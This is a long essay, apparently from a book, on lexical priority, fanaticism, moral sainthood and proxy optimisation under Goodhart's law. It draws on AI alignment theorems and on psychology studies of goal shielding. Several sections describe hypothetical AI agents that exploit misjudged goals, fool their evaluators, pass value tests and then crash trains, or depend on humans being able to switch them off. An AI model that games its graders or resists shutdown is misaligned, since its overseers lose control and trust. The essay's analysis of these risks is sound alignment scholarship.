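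Even those ties become rare when outcomes are uncertain. A father who gave his daughter's safety lexical priority would rank any plan by its risk to her before considering anything else. He could never drive her to the beach if staying at home was even slightly safer. Parents who say that safety comes first still drive their children to the beach, so they presumably mean that they give it a very large weight.

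Lexical priority breaks the continuity axiom, on which the existence of a single utility function depends. Suppose that the agent ranks gambles by the expected amount of x and uses y only to break ties. Take three outcomes:

- A: one unit of x and no y.
- B: no x and five units of y.
- C: nothing.

She prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that some gamble between A and C be worse than B. But a gamble that gives her A with probability p has an expected p units of x, while B has none. She therefore prefers the gamble for every p above zero, even one in a billion, which violates continuity. A utility function can't describe her preferences, because if A had any finite utility, a small enough chance of A would be worth less than B. Her preferences can still satisfy the other three axioms, and two numbers for each option, compared in order, would describe them.

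In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) ranked basic liberties ahead of economic gains. He saw that such a ranking makes sense only if people can fully satisfy the first principle. If that principle required them to maximise something, they would never get to the others.

One can avoid this by giving x priority only up to a threshold. Suppose Marta needs six hours of cello practice a week to keep her place in an orchestra, and beyond that only friendship counts. If she has ten hours, she practises for six and spends four with friends, but if she has only five, she spends them all practising. This fits many people who pursue one thing in hard times and return to the rest of their lives afterwards, whereas someone who gave practice unlimited priority would go on practising however many hours she had.

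A strict threshold still causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. If Marta must first make it as probable as possible that she keeps her place, she can always practise a little more to be on the safe side, much as a machine that must make at least 60 paperclips can always build another factory. A steep but finite weight works better. Let

U = 1,000 × min(x, 6) + y,

where min(x, 6) is x or 6, whichever is smaller. Marta still divides ten hours six to four. But she would accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk of falling an hour short in return for one more hour with Anna, since the risk costs her 0.1 and the hour is worth 1. This satisfies continuity, and it is probably closer to what people mean when they say that something comes first.

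### A tiny chance of an enormous gain

An agent who gives no value lexical priority can still behave almost as if she did, if one of her options has a small chance of an enormous gain. Suppose she can have 5 units of value for certain, or a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million units and otherwise nothing. The expected value of the gamble is

0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10,

so an agent who maximises expected value takes it, and 999,999 times in a million she gets nothing. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, a prize a thousand times larger would restore the same expected value.

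Decision theorists call the general principle fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability above zero, however small, and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that getting V with that probability is better than getting v for certain. (R. M. Hare used "fanatic" differently, for someone who would uphold an ideal even as one of its victims.) Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies computation with an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of eventually making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Maximising expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the $2,000 could instead save a billion people from malaria.

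The donor who chooses the research still cares about malaria. She counts the life at its full value, but the research outweighs it. Barrett writes in *In Defence of Moderation* that such a choice usually strikes people as an obvious counterexample to expected value theory.

Wilkinson thinks we should distrust that reaction. Jurors in one study were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If people treat such different probabilities alike, their intuitions about very small ones aren't very reliable.

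He also considers Bradley Monton's argument that each of us has only one life. Maximising expected value is often defended as doing best in the long run, but nobody lives long enough to take the one-in-a-million gamble about 700,000 times, which is what it would take to have an even chance of winning once. Wilkinson accepts that this matters when only your own life is at stake, but replies that countless people make moral choices, and some of their long shots will succeed. This is a fair reply for someone who cares only about how the world goes, provided there are enough independent gambles.

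Wilkinson's positive case begins with an argument from Nicholas Beckstead and doesn't assume that one should maximise expected value. Saving 10¹⁰ lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain, and a slightly smaller probability of saving vastly more lives seems better again. If one can always improve a gamble by such a trade, and betterness is transitive, then after about 13.8 million steps a chance of less than one in a million of saving an enormous number of lives is better than saving one life for certain. An opponent must say that at some point no increase in the number of lives saved could compensate for a minute drop in probability. Wilkinson grants that this may seem easy to accept.

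Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, note that an opponent can deny that such trades are always worth making. Someone might reasonably take a 10 per cent risk of losing everything when one life is at stake and refuse the same risk when a billion are. On this view, how cautious a person may be depends on the stakes, so her attitude to a small gamble doesn't commit her to the same attitude when the stakes are multiplied.

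The standard way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper bound on utility, so that larger and larger amounts of value add less and less to it. With v for the amount of value, let

u(v) = 100v / (100 + v).

u never reaches 100, however large v is. The 5 certain units have a utility of about 4.8. A one-in-a-million chance of any prize has an expected utility below 0.0001, so the agent takes the 5 units.

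But her choices now depend on scale. Offered 5 for certain or a 60 per cent chance of 10, she gambles, because the gamble has an expected utility of about 5.5 (0.6 × 9.1) and the certain 5 has a utility of 4.8. If both prizes are a thousand times larger, she prefers the certain 5,000, which has a utility of 98, to the gamble, which has an expected utility of 59. Wilkinson accepts diminishing returns for money or apples, but he thinks they make no sense for moral value itself, since one more unit of value is by definition one unit better, and the billionth life saved matters as much as the first.

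Her choices also depend on distant events that she can't affect. Suppose a million units of value already exist because life in ancient Egypt went very well, and u applies to the total. She then reverses her earlier choice and prefers the 60 per cent chance of 10,000 more to a certain 5,000, because the curve is nearly straight over such a small range. It seems absurd that a donor should have to research ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

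Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism can't escape this sort of objection just by ignoring whatever value is already fixed, because they may not know how much value there was in the past. Suppose their uncertainty is spread over many millions of units, with a significant chance of extreme totals. Adding 5 units for certain then helps to reach a given total only if the past fell no more than 5 short of it, which is very unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of an enormous gain raises the probability of reaching each total by more. Someone who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore judge the long shot better, even if she would reject it once she knew exactly what had happened. In Wilkinson's final objection, such a person could spend years excavating ancient Indus Valley sites, knowing that whatever she found would lead her to judge the long shot no better than the sure thing,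 yet she would have to judge it better until she had finished digging.

These are strong objections, but fanatics face similar ones. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, argues that the general principle behind the Indus Valley objection conflicts with fanaticism too. He uses the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The game pays 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Suppose you hold a ticket for one game and could swap it for a ticket to another, for a fee of 1 unit. Before the game you refuse, since the tickets are equally good. But once you have seen what you won, whatever it is, paying for the new ticket has the higher expected value. You knew this in advance, so you too made a judgement you were certain to reverse.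 Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, lists money pumps among the other arguments against fanaticism. Wilkinson has since defended the Egyptian argument against Russell in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends the middle position that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. That seems the best reading of a debate in which each side can show that the other's view has strange implications. If he is right, the donor may support the speculative research, but its expected value doesn't require her to.

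Fanaticism is also less of a threat to someone deciding how to live than to someone who wants to increase a total, such as the number of happy lives in the universe. That number has no obvious upper limit, but Marta's own good may well have a natural one, since nothing that could happen in her week would be 10 million times as good for her as an evening with Anna.

### When other interests become mere means

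An aim can also displace others by changing how a person regards them. In "Moral Saints" (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf described a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. The Loving Saint does this happily because his happiness comes from making others happy, while the Rational Saint has ordinary desires but sacrifices them to duty. Neither has time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his tennis, since he could always use that time to help someone. Wolf was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were moral saints.

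Wolf objects less to the time that moral sainthood takes up than to its effect on a person's other desires. Someone determined to become a concert pianist also gives up a great deal, but Wolf thinks that ambition is usually one desire among others and wins because it is stronger. The desire to be as morally good as possible tends to act as a higher desire. The person judges other desires by it, and it absorbs or demotes them. An interest in cooking is then acceptable only if it serves the moral aim. A saint may go on giving dinners if they happen to raise money for famine relief, but it is a matter of luck that they do.

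Outranking an interest and demoting it have different effects on the utility function. With U = 3x + 2y, y is outranked, because it keeps its weight of 2 even when it receives no hours. Demotion removes the second term, so y matters only insofar as it increases x. Both agents spend all ten hours on x, but they differ when y takes no time away from x. If Marta's friendships are merely outranked, she enjoys Anna's company on the train. If they are demoted, she no longer values friendship for its own sake. She asks whether the conversation will make her play better, and unless she finds that it will, she has no reason to care whether Anna comes.

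Aims other than morality can also demote everything else a person values. A pianist who judges every meal, holiday and friendship by its effect on her playing has demoted them as thoroughly as Wolf's saint has. Wolf may be right that morality is especially prone to this, because moral standards are supposed to have authority over everything else a person does. But the difference between the pianist and the saint then lies in how each holds the aim, and an obsessive pianist could hold hers the way the saint does.

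Defenders of maximising could answer, much as Railton did in the case of Juan and his wife, Linda, that a sensible saint would leave room for the oboe, since people who love only duty burn out and do less good. Wolf anticipated a reply like this, and thought a utilitarian who approved of such interests for the happiness they produced would still value them in the wrong way, because someone who loves the oboe doesn't love it as a contribution to general happiness. A follower of Railton can insist that Juan loves Linda for herself, and so hasn't demoted her in his own mind, whatever standard he would use to judge his life as a whole.

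Robert Adams replied in "Saints" (1984) that Wolf had described someone quite unlike the people we call saints. Francis of Assisi and Gandhi weren't bland, and Adams denied that being a saint means making each action as morally good as possible. He seems right about the saints, and his reply suggests that a person can be wholly devoted to the good without judging every hour by it. But it doesn't defend the ideal Wolf attacked, because she was criticising the person who does judge every hour that way.

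## Optimising a goal that leaves out or misjudges what is valued

So far, we have assumed that an agent's utility function accurately records what she values. But an agent can also neglect something because the goal she is pursuing leaves out some of what she values. For example, Marta forgot to mention her friends to her teacher, so she got a timetable designed only to make her play better. A more skilful teacher wouldn't have helped, because the better a timetable serves that goal, the less time it is likely to leave for anything else.

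A proxy objective is a goal that stands in for what someone values and may omit or misweigh parts of it. People use proxies because what they value is often hard to measure. For example, schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared bubonic plague paid rat catchers for every dead rat. As the story is usually told, some people then began to breed rats to collect the payments.

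Proxies often work at first and fail later, partly because the improvements that involve no trade-off run out. A situation is Pareto optimal when nobody can improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. *Constructing Goodhart* points out that an organisation is usually in such a situation once it has made all the easy improvements. If it then pushes up one measure, something else has to suffer. That might still be a good trade, depending on whether the losses exceed the gains.

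### A goal that names only some of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world. Her utility rises with each attribute, but they all draw on the same limited resources, so she has to trade them off. She can't change the world herself and relies on a robot. She gives it a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot raises the proxy as far as it can.

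Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Their utility is A + B + C + D. Attention and screen space are limited, so

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

An even split gives 5 units of each attribute and a total of 20, the highest possible. But the designers tell the system to maximise A + B, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with C and D at zero and A and B at √50, or about 7.07 each, for a total of only about 14.1.

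Suppose the site starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. With invented starting figures, it might go through these stages:

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy, A + B | Utility, A + B + C + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and utility rise together until the second row, so a designer who compared them early would have found the proxy reliable. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls. The trade-off is worst in the last step, where the proxy gains about 0.14 while diversity and well-being each lose a whole unit.

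C and D had to end at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, as their first theorem, that if the robot settles in some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose it had settled with some diversity left:

1. The robot could reduce diversity slightly without lowering the proxy, which doesn't include diversity.
2. That would free some resources, because every attribute uses them.
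3. The robot could spend those resources on a little more revenue, which would raise the proxy.
4. The proxy therefore wasn't as high as it could be, and the robot wouldn't have settled there.

The outcome is a corner solution, but the robot never weighed diversity against revenue. The theorem also doesn't show that the outcome is bad, because having no diversity might be about right if diversity were worth almost nothing.

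The second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee that optimising the proxy eventually does harm. The first is that, for every u, the states within the resource limit that have a utility of at least u must form a compact set, ignoring any minimum for the attributes. Roughly, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, either you exceed the resource limit or utility drops below u. The second condition is that some attribute the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. If both hold, a robot optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually brings utility to or below any given level, however low, regardless of how it optimises. Compactness is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

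Compactness holds if, among other things, each extra unit of resources put into an attribute adds less utility as the attribute grows, with the gain shrinking towards zero. These diminishing returns usually make it best for Marta to divide her hours, and they also make it harmful for her to optimise only part of what she values.

### When a proxy does harm

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but thinks the second doesn't explain why proxies fail. He uses a simpler example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, utility is x + y, and the resource limit is

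2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of about 6.64. If we maximise happiness alone, beauty falls to zero and happiness reaches about 4.25, which is then the total. Whether this leaves us worse off depends on where we began. If we began with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If we began with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25, because many resources were unused and there was less beauty to lose.

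The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to distinguish them. The theorem implies that optimising the proxy would be terrible if beauty could fall low enough, but here it can't. Neth argues that the condition is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If nothing could be worse than −100, every state within the resource limit would have a utility of at least −100. Those states extend without end once we ignore the minimums, so they don't form a compact set. Yet proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

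He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible state, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives every unmentioned feature to its minimum, so it can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave us worse off than doing nothing. Suppose a university department counts publications as a proxy for good research. If no number of trivial papers would be as good as what the department produces now, then Actual Balance holds and the department shouldn't maximise its count.

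These conditions also assume less about utility. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, which may leave some pairs unranked. Someone like Marta, who can't rank the orchestra against vet school, could still be sure that a life without friends would be worse than the one she has.

Actual Balance nearly assumes what it is meant to explain. If losing all of some feature would leave us worse off than we are, then so will a process that removes all of it. But the condition is still useful, because we can often tell whether it holds without measuring the feature. Marta can't measure her friendships, but she can ask whether she would rather have her present life or the best possible cello career with no friends.

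Using even a bad proxy can be better than doing without one if the alternative uses up too much utility. Suppose the website's designers could discover their full utility function and maximise it, but would lose 7 units in doing so. They would end up with 20 − 7 = 13, less than the 14.1 they get from the proxy. If they started at 16, however, leaving the site alone would be better than either.

Neth concludes that people face a dilemma when they try to apply decision theory. They are supposed to maximise a utility function, but a function broad enough to capture everything they value is usually too complicated to write down, while one narrow enough to write down leaves things out. Having consistent preferences doesn't solve the problem, since an agent that maximises a proxy has them too. He therefore argues that consequentialist decision methods, including cost-benefit analysis and effective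 altruism, are often self-defeating in the long run.

Railton could accept that conclusion, because it concerns maximising as a way of deciding, not as a standard for judging acts. The results also concern a fixed proxy that someone pursues until it can go no higher. Neth says explicitly that they don't imply anything about how soon the harm begins. A charity that compares programmes by cost per life saved may do a great deal of good before relying on that measure leads it to choose badly, if it ever does.

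### Including everything at the wrong rates

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that these problems can arise even when the goal leaves nothing out. In one of its models, the agent's goal rises with every attribute that people care about, and is wrong only in how it trades one attribute for another. For example, people might value 2a + b while the agent maximises a + 2b.

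Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which one can't raise any attribute without lowering another. If the possible amounts of every attribute are limited, optimising a goal that rises with every attribute always leads to the frontier, since anywhere else the agent could raise one attribute without lowering any other. It could lead to any point on the frontier, because for each point one can construct such a goal that is highest exactly there. So, for any level of utility, some goal of this kind reliably leads to that level or below if and only if some point on the frontier has utility that low.

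In one example, an AI system buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its objectives are to serve many meals and to satisfy customers, and it has reliable data on both. Better ingredients cost more, so using them means serving fewer meals. At one extreme of this trade-off, the system serves as many meals as the budget allows and customers get no satisfaction from them. A goal can give credit for both meals and satisfaction and still be highest at that point.

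The website shows how much the size of the error matters. Suppose the designers include all four attributes but give diversity and well-being a hundredth of the weight of the other two. A system that maximises

100A + 100B + C + D

ends with about 7.07 units each of A and B and 0.07 each of C and D. The total is about 14.3, hardly better than the 14.1 they got by leaving C and D out. If the weights are only 2, 2, 1 and 1, the total is about 19, not far below the best possible 20. The frontier also includes a state with 10 units of revenue and nothing else. By the theorem, some goal that rises with all four attributes leads there, and the total is then only 10.

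The effect of misjudging a value also depends on the shape of the frontier. When Marta divided ten hours with constant returns, she valued an hour of cello at 3 and an hour with friends at 2. If she writes down 3.1 for friends by mistake, she gives them all ten hours and gets 20 units instead of 30. On the website's curved frontier, an error of that size would make much less difference.

Cross and colleagues also consider tests that compare an agent's values with people's values, one state at a time. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. People rate three settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth at 0 because it makes two trains crash. The agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1. It would pass any test that allowed disagreement about one setting in four, and would then crash the trains. In a continuous version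 of the model, such an agent exists however strict the test is, provided the test allows some disagreement. Its ratings are roughly the human ratings with a very thin spike added at the worst state.

These proofs show that bad goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the goal with the spike not particularly natural. Estimating how likely such goals are requires assuming how probable each possible goal is before training. An obvious assumption is that simpler goals are more likely, but simplicity can be measured in many ways, and a given goal's probability can come out very high or very low depending on the measure. So the theorems refute the claim that including everything people value guarantees a good result, but they don't show that a careful attempt to include everything will probably end badly.

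### How a search finds mistakes

The railway agent rated three settings correctly and one wrongly, and it chose the wrongly rated one because its rating was the highest. A search for the highest score tends to find mistakes even when they are random. Suppose Marta compares twenty equally good summer courses, each worth 10, and her estimates have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Her estimate for the course she rates highest will be about 13.7 on average, because she is choosing the one she has overestimated most. If she compares a thousand such courses, her highest estimate will be about 16.5 on average.

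This effect is called the optimiser's curse. When the options really differ, a wider search is often worthwhile because it finds better options as well as bigger errors. The curse is most dangerous when some possible errors are much larger than any real difference between the options.

Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, argues that an agent can avoid the worst effects of misjudging what is valued if it values the thing itself instead of searching for plans that score highest on an estimate of it. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares only about her judgement, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her, since a plan that fools her completely could score higher than any honest effort.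 She would then have to judge correctly every plan he might think of to make sure he works hard.

Someone who cares about working hard can still misjudge a plan, but they aren't looking for plans they would misjudge. If they foresee that a line of thought would end in self-deception, they have a reason to avoid it, because they would work less as a result. Similarly, Marta might value playing well, or she might look for whatever would leave her most convinced that she plays well. In the second case, a teacher who flattered her would be ideal.

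Turner sees values as influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. A person who likes sweets tends to choose them when she is hungry or sees a bowl of them, but her liking is not a number she could maximise. Such influences needn't be perfect. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, yet both value doing well at school and will probably do well. This fits the accounts on which valuing something partly consists in treating it as a reason, since a reason can affect many decisions without being a score to maximise.

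Every agent that plans has to choose between plans using its own estimates, so none can completely avoid the optimiser's curse. Turner agrees, but distinguishes a small error from the largest possible one. Someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may choose the wrong one, but she is unlikely to come to much harm. This is right about people who consider a few sensible plans, but Turner also sketches an agent that values diamonds and keeps changing its plan as long as it predicts that the change will lead to more of them. The more changes it considers, the more this resembles a search for the highest estimate, so its safety depends on how well it can recognise the plans it is likely to misjudge.

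A different objection, from one reader of the essay, is that reflective agents revise their own values. Suppose the boy moves to a tropical island, where he takes his lessons by video and his grandmother keeps baking him cakes. The habits that kept him working at school no longer help. To keep working, he has to notice that he values hard work, make it an explicit goal and plan for it. The reader expects an advanced AI to do the same with all its values and eventually combine them into a single utility function, which could leave out or distort some of its original values. Similarly, a kind person might turn "don't kill" and "be a good friend" into a strict utilitarianism and then override both.

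Another reader replied that the boy's existing values would lead him to adopt the explicit goal and would keep influencing how he pursued it. The reader also doubted that many children who care about not killing and being good friends abandon those values when they become reflective adults. The reply is reassuring about people but is weaker evidence about machines, which needn't develop as people do. Still, the objection shows only that an agent could replace its values with a single formula. An agent that foresaw that doing so would damage what it cares about would have a reason not to.

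The distinction also doesn't help if the agent has the wrong values. An AI that values something slightly different from what its designers wanted might seem to them to be exploiting the difference. Turner replies that a child who prefers mocha to his parent's latte isn't searching for ways to disagree. But he grants that a superintelligence that valued paperclips and not people would be deadly. Valuing paperclips directly keeps it from fooling itself about paperclips, but doesn't make it safe for people.

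### Revising the goal or stopping in time

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that, with a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the set of unmentioned attributes is large and partly unknown. The rule can also prevent good trades. If the website starts with 7 units each of diversity and well-being and may not reduce either, it has no resources to raise revenue or engagement, and it stays at 16.

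The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage, the designers name the attributes that would currently add the most utility for the resources they use. On the website, these are at first revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, none is more worth increasing than the others, and the designers should stop. The method guarantees an improvement as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the designers to respond. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The designers can approach the best possible state by combining the two remedies and, at each step, trading only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one.

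Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one contributes to utility. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He also considers a more modest policy, "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best proxy available, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving. It resembles the early stopping that Karwowski and colleagues proposed in 2024 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

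That is good advice, but it can fail. If Marta's friends keep inviting her for six months before they give up, she may notice the harm too late. If she is also sleeping badly or a friend has moved away, she may blame the wrong cause. The policy works for a machine only if the machine lets people switch it off. Using several measures at once helps with some of this, since a gain on only one of them is suspicious, but they may all miss the same thing.

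### Weaker forms of optimisation

Building diminishing returns into a goal doesn't protect an attribute that the goal leaves out. The first theorem applies to any proxy that always rises with the attributes it includes, however slowly. If the website maximises ln A + ln B instead of A + B, diversity and well-being still end at zero.

They do help when the goal includes everything but gets the weights wrong. With weights of 100, 100, 1 and 1, the linear goal led to a total of about 14.3. If the system maximises

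100 ln A + 100 ln B + ln C + ln D,

the total is about 15.5. With weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1, the logarithms raise it from about 19.0 to 19.7. So diminishing returns reduce the cost of misjudging a value, as long as the goal includes it.

The first theorem does not apply to a goal that stops rising altogether. If the system gets no further credit once revenue and engagement have each reached 5, it has no reason to reduce diversity further. But it also has no reason to protect diversity, and might reduce it by accident. Heitzig's agents, which aim for a range, have the same weakness.

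Cross and colleagues recommend research into AI designs that limit how hard a system optimises, such as the quantilizers that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts from an ordinary way of generating options, such as a competent person coming up with plans, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of them instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. If there are 1,000 equally likely plans and q is 1 per cent, it picks one of the ten that score highest.

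Suppose one of the 1,000 plans is a disaster whose score, by mistake, is the highest of all. A maximiser is certain to choose it. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 1-in-1,000 chance of choosing it, and the quantilizer has a 1-in-10 chance. In general, a quantilizer can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the ordinary way of choosing, so

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the ordinary way of choosing.

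This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why, which makes it useful against omissions that nobody has noticed.

The protection depends on how safe the ordinary plans are. If one in ten of them would do serious harm, the limit gives no protection when q is 1 per cent. The protection also weakens when the agent acts repeatedly. An agent that faces a fresh 1-in-10 risk every day has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one disaster in ten days. A larger q is safer but gives up more of the benefit, and a quantilizer will rarely find a brilliant plan that no ordinary person would have considered. None of the theorems about bad proxies shows how to choose q, so the designers have to judge how far to trust the score and how bad the worst mistakes could be.

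### Maximising when unsure what matters

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave people similar advice in 2022. He warned effective altruists that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are very sure you have chosen the right thing. Since nobody is sure exactly what doing the most good means, he recommended moderation and a mixture of values. He thought most effective altruists already lived this way.

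A committed maximiser can respond to uncertainty about what matters by including it in the calculation. If she is unsure whether friendship matters for its own sake, she can give it, say, half the weight it would have if she were sure that it did. She may well then find that keeping her friends maximises the expected total. If so, her uncertainty is a reason to maximise a broader goal rather than to stop maximising.

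This works only for the doubts she has thought of. A value she has never noticed or has forgotten to include gets no weight, so the first theorem applies to it as it did to the website's diversity. When Marta asked for the timetable, she left out her friends without thinking, not because she doubted that they mattered, so a calculation that included all her doubts would have left them out too.

Karnofsky's warning is therefore strongest for choices that are hard to reverse and would leave almost nothing for the rest of life. Moderation can also do harm. If a donor has good evidence that one programme saves ten times as many lives as another, and is giving only a small part of what she has, then splitting the gift in case she has overlooked something could mean that fewer people are saved. Marta's case is different, because a few evenings a week would set her back little as a cellist, and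 she might learn from them what her timetable had left out.

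## Evidence that people and language models narrow to one goal

Marta, the website and the railway switches are invented, so only observation can show whether real people and machines narrow to one goal in the same way. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades, and AI researchers have begun to look for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots. Such studies can explain a person's neglect of other goals without justifying it.

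### Goal shielding

Someone preparing a lecture does better if an e-mail from a friend doesn't start her thinking about Saturday's party. Psychologists use the term "goal shielding" for the way an active goal keeps other goals out of mind. *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) reports six studies in which activating a goal people were committed to made their other goals harder to bring to mind. The strength of the effect depended on people's commitment and tenacity, among other traits.

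People also suppressed a goal more if it served the same larger purpose as the active one, and less if it helped them achieve the active one. If Marta also plays the piano, committing herself to the cello should push the piano out of her mind especially strongly, since both are ways of making music. It should push swimming out less if swimming strengthens her back for playing. Shah and colleagues found that shielding helped people reach their goals, so it seems to be an ordinary part of pursuing them.

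Veling and van Knippenberg (2006), in *Shielding Intentions from Distraction*, tested whether a trivial intention has a similar effect. Dutch students memorised the names of six fruits and six animals. They then saw strings of letters on a screen and pressed one key for real words and another for nonsense. After three particular words, such as "peach", "melon" and "mango", they also had to press the space bar. If this intention suppressed whatever might interfere with it, the students would be slower to recognise the other fruits than the animals. (For some students, the animals were the targets instead.)

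The 71 students in the analysis took an average of 698 milliseconds to recognise the competing words and 668 to recognise the unrelated ones. In a second experiment, 53 students had five target words, each shown only once, and the averages were 890 and 811 milliseconds. Both effects are small, at 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations. Students who slowed down more on the competing words also tended to press the space bar sooner, which fits the idea that shielding is useful. However, the correlation was modest, and in the second experiment it narrowly missed statistical significance.

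The people in these experiments didn't value pressing a space bar, and they took 30 milliseconds longer to recognise a word but hadn't forgotten it. The results make it plausible that Marta is a little less likely to think of Anna while practising. They don't show that the effect would last until the evening, let alone that Anna would come to matter less to her.

*The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (Köpetz, 2007), a dissertation on how people look for activities that serve several goals at once, provides some further support for shielding. It also found that strong commitment to one goal suppressed an alternative. But Arie Kruglanski, a co-author of the 2002 studies, chaired Köpetz's committee, so this isn't independent confirmation. Veling and van Knippenberg worked elsewhere, but they extended the idea to new material instead of repeating the original studies.

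Some related findings have failed to replicate. In 2003, Fishbach, Friedman and Kruglanski reported that a temptation brings to mind the goal it threatens, whereas thinking about the goal suppresses the temptation. A later replication attempt with words about exercise and sitting found that each kind of word made the other easier to recognise, so thinking about exercise didn't suppress thoughts of sitting. Another well-known claim was that people do better on a demanding task after seeing words such as "strive" and "attain". *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) found no such effect in 98 people, or in another 66 tested with a delay that was supposed to strengthen it. These experiments didn't test whether an active goal suppresses others, but they are a reason for caution about studies that use words to activate goals.

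The explanation is uncertain too. *Whither Inhibition?* (Werner, Inzlicht and Ford, 2022) argues that psychologists have debated inhibition for a century without agreeing on what it is. So even if people reliably respond more slowly to competing words, it may not be because a goal is actively suppressing those words.

People also turn to other goals once one is going well. In two experiments with a similar word task, participants could earn a bonus by meeting one target for accuracy and another for speed. Those who learned halfway through that they were ahead on one target eased off on it and did better on the other. If Marta's teacher told her that she was already good enough for the audition, she might well ring Anna. But this works only for a goal that one can be ahead of, which rules out a goal like playing as well as possible.

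### Narrow instructions and difficult targets

In 1990, Staw and Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph, supposedly for a brochure promoting their business college, that contained both grammatical errors and blatant errors of content. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2013) reports that students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students given an explicit goal of correcting the grammar or the content.

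The students with a narrow goal may have wanted the brochure to be right as much as the others did. Perhaps they didn't see the other errors, or saw them and assumed that someone else would deal with them. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watched a video of a ball game and counted the passes between players in white shirts. Many didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk into the middle of the game and thump their chest. Attention to a task can be enough to make someone miss something obvious, even if they haven't judged it unimportant.

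This can't be the whole explanation when people have been given both goals. In a study by Gilliland and Landis that Ordóñez and colleagues also describe, participants selected stocks with one goal for quantity and another for quality. When both goals were difficult, they sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. That may have been sensible for them, because people often get no credit for narrowly missing a target, so someone who can't meet two targets may do better by abandoning one than by falling short of both. Similarly, in Marta's case of increasing returns, dividing her hours almost evenly gave the worst result. If this is why participants sacrificed quality, a manager who adds a second difficult target to protect quality may not protect it at all.

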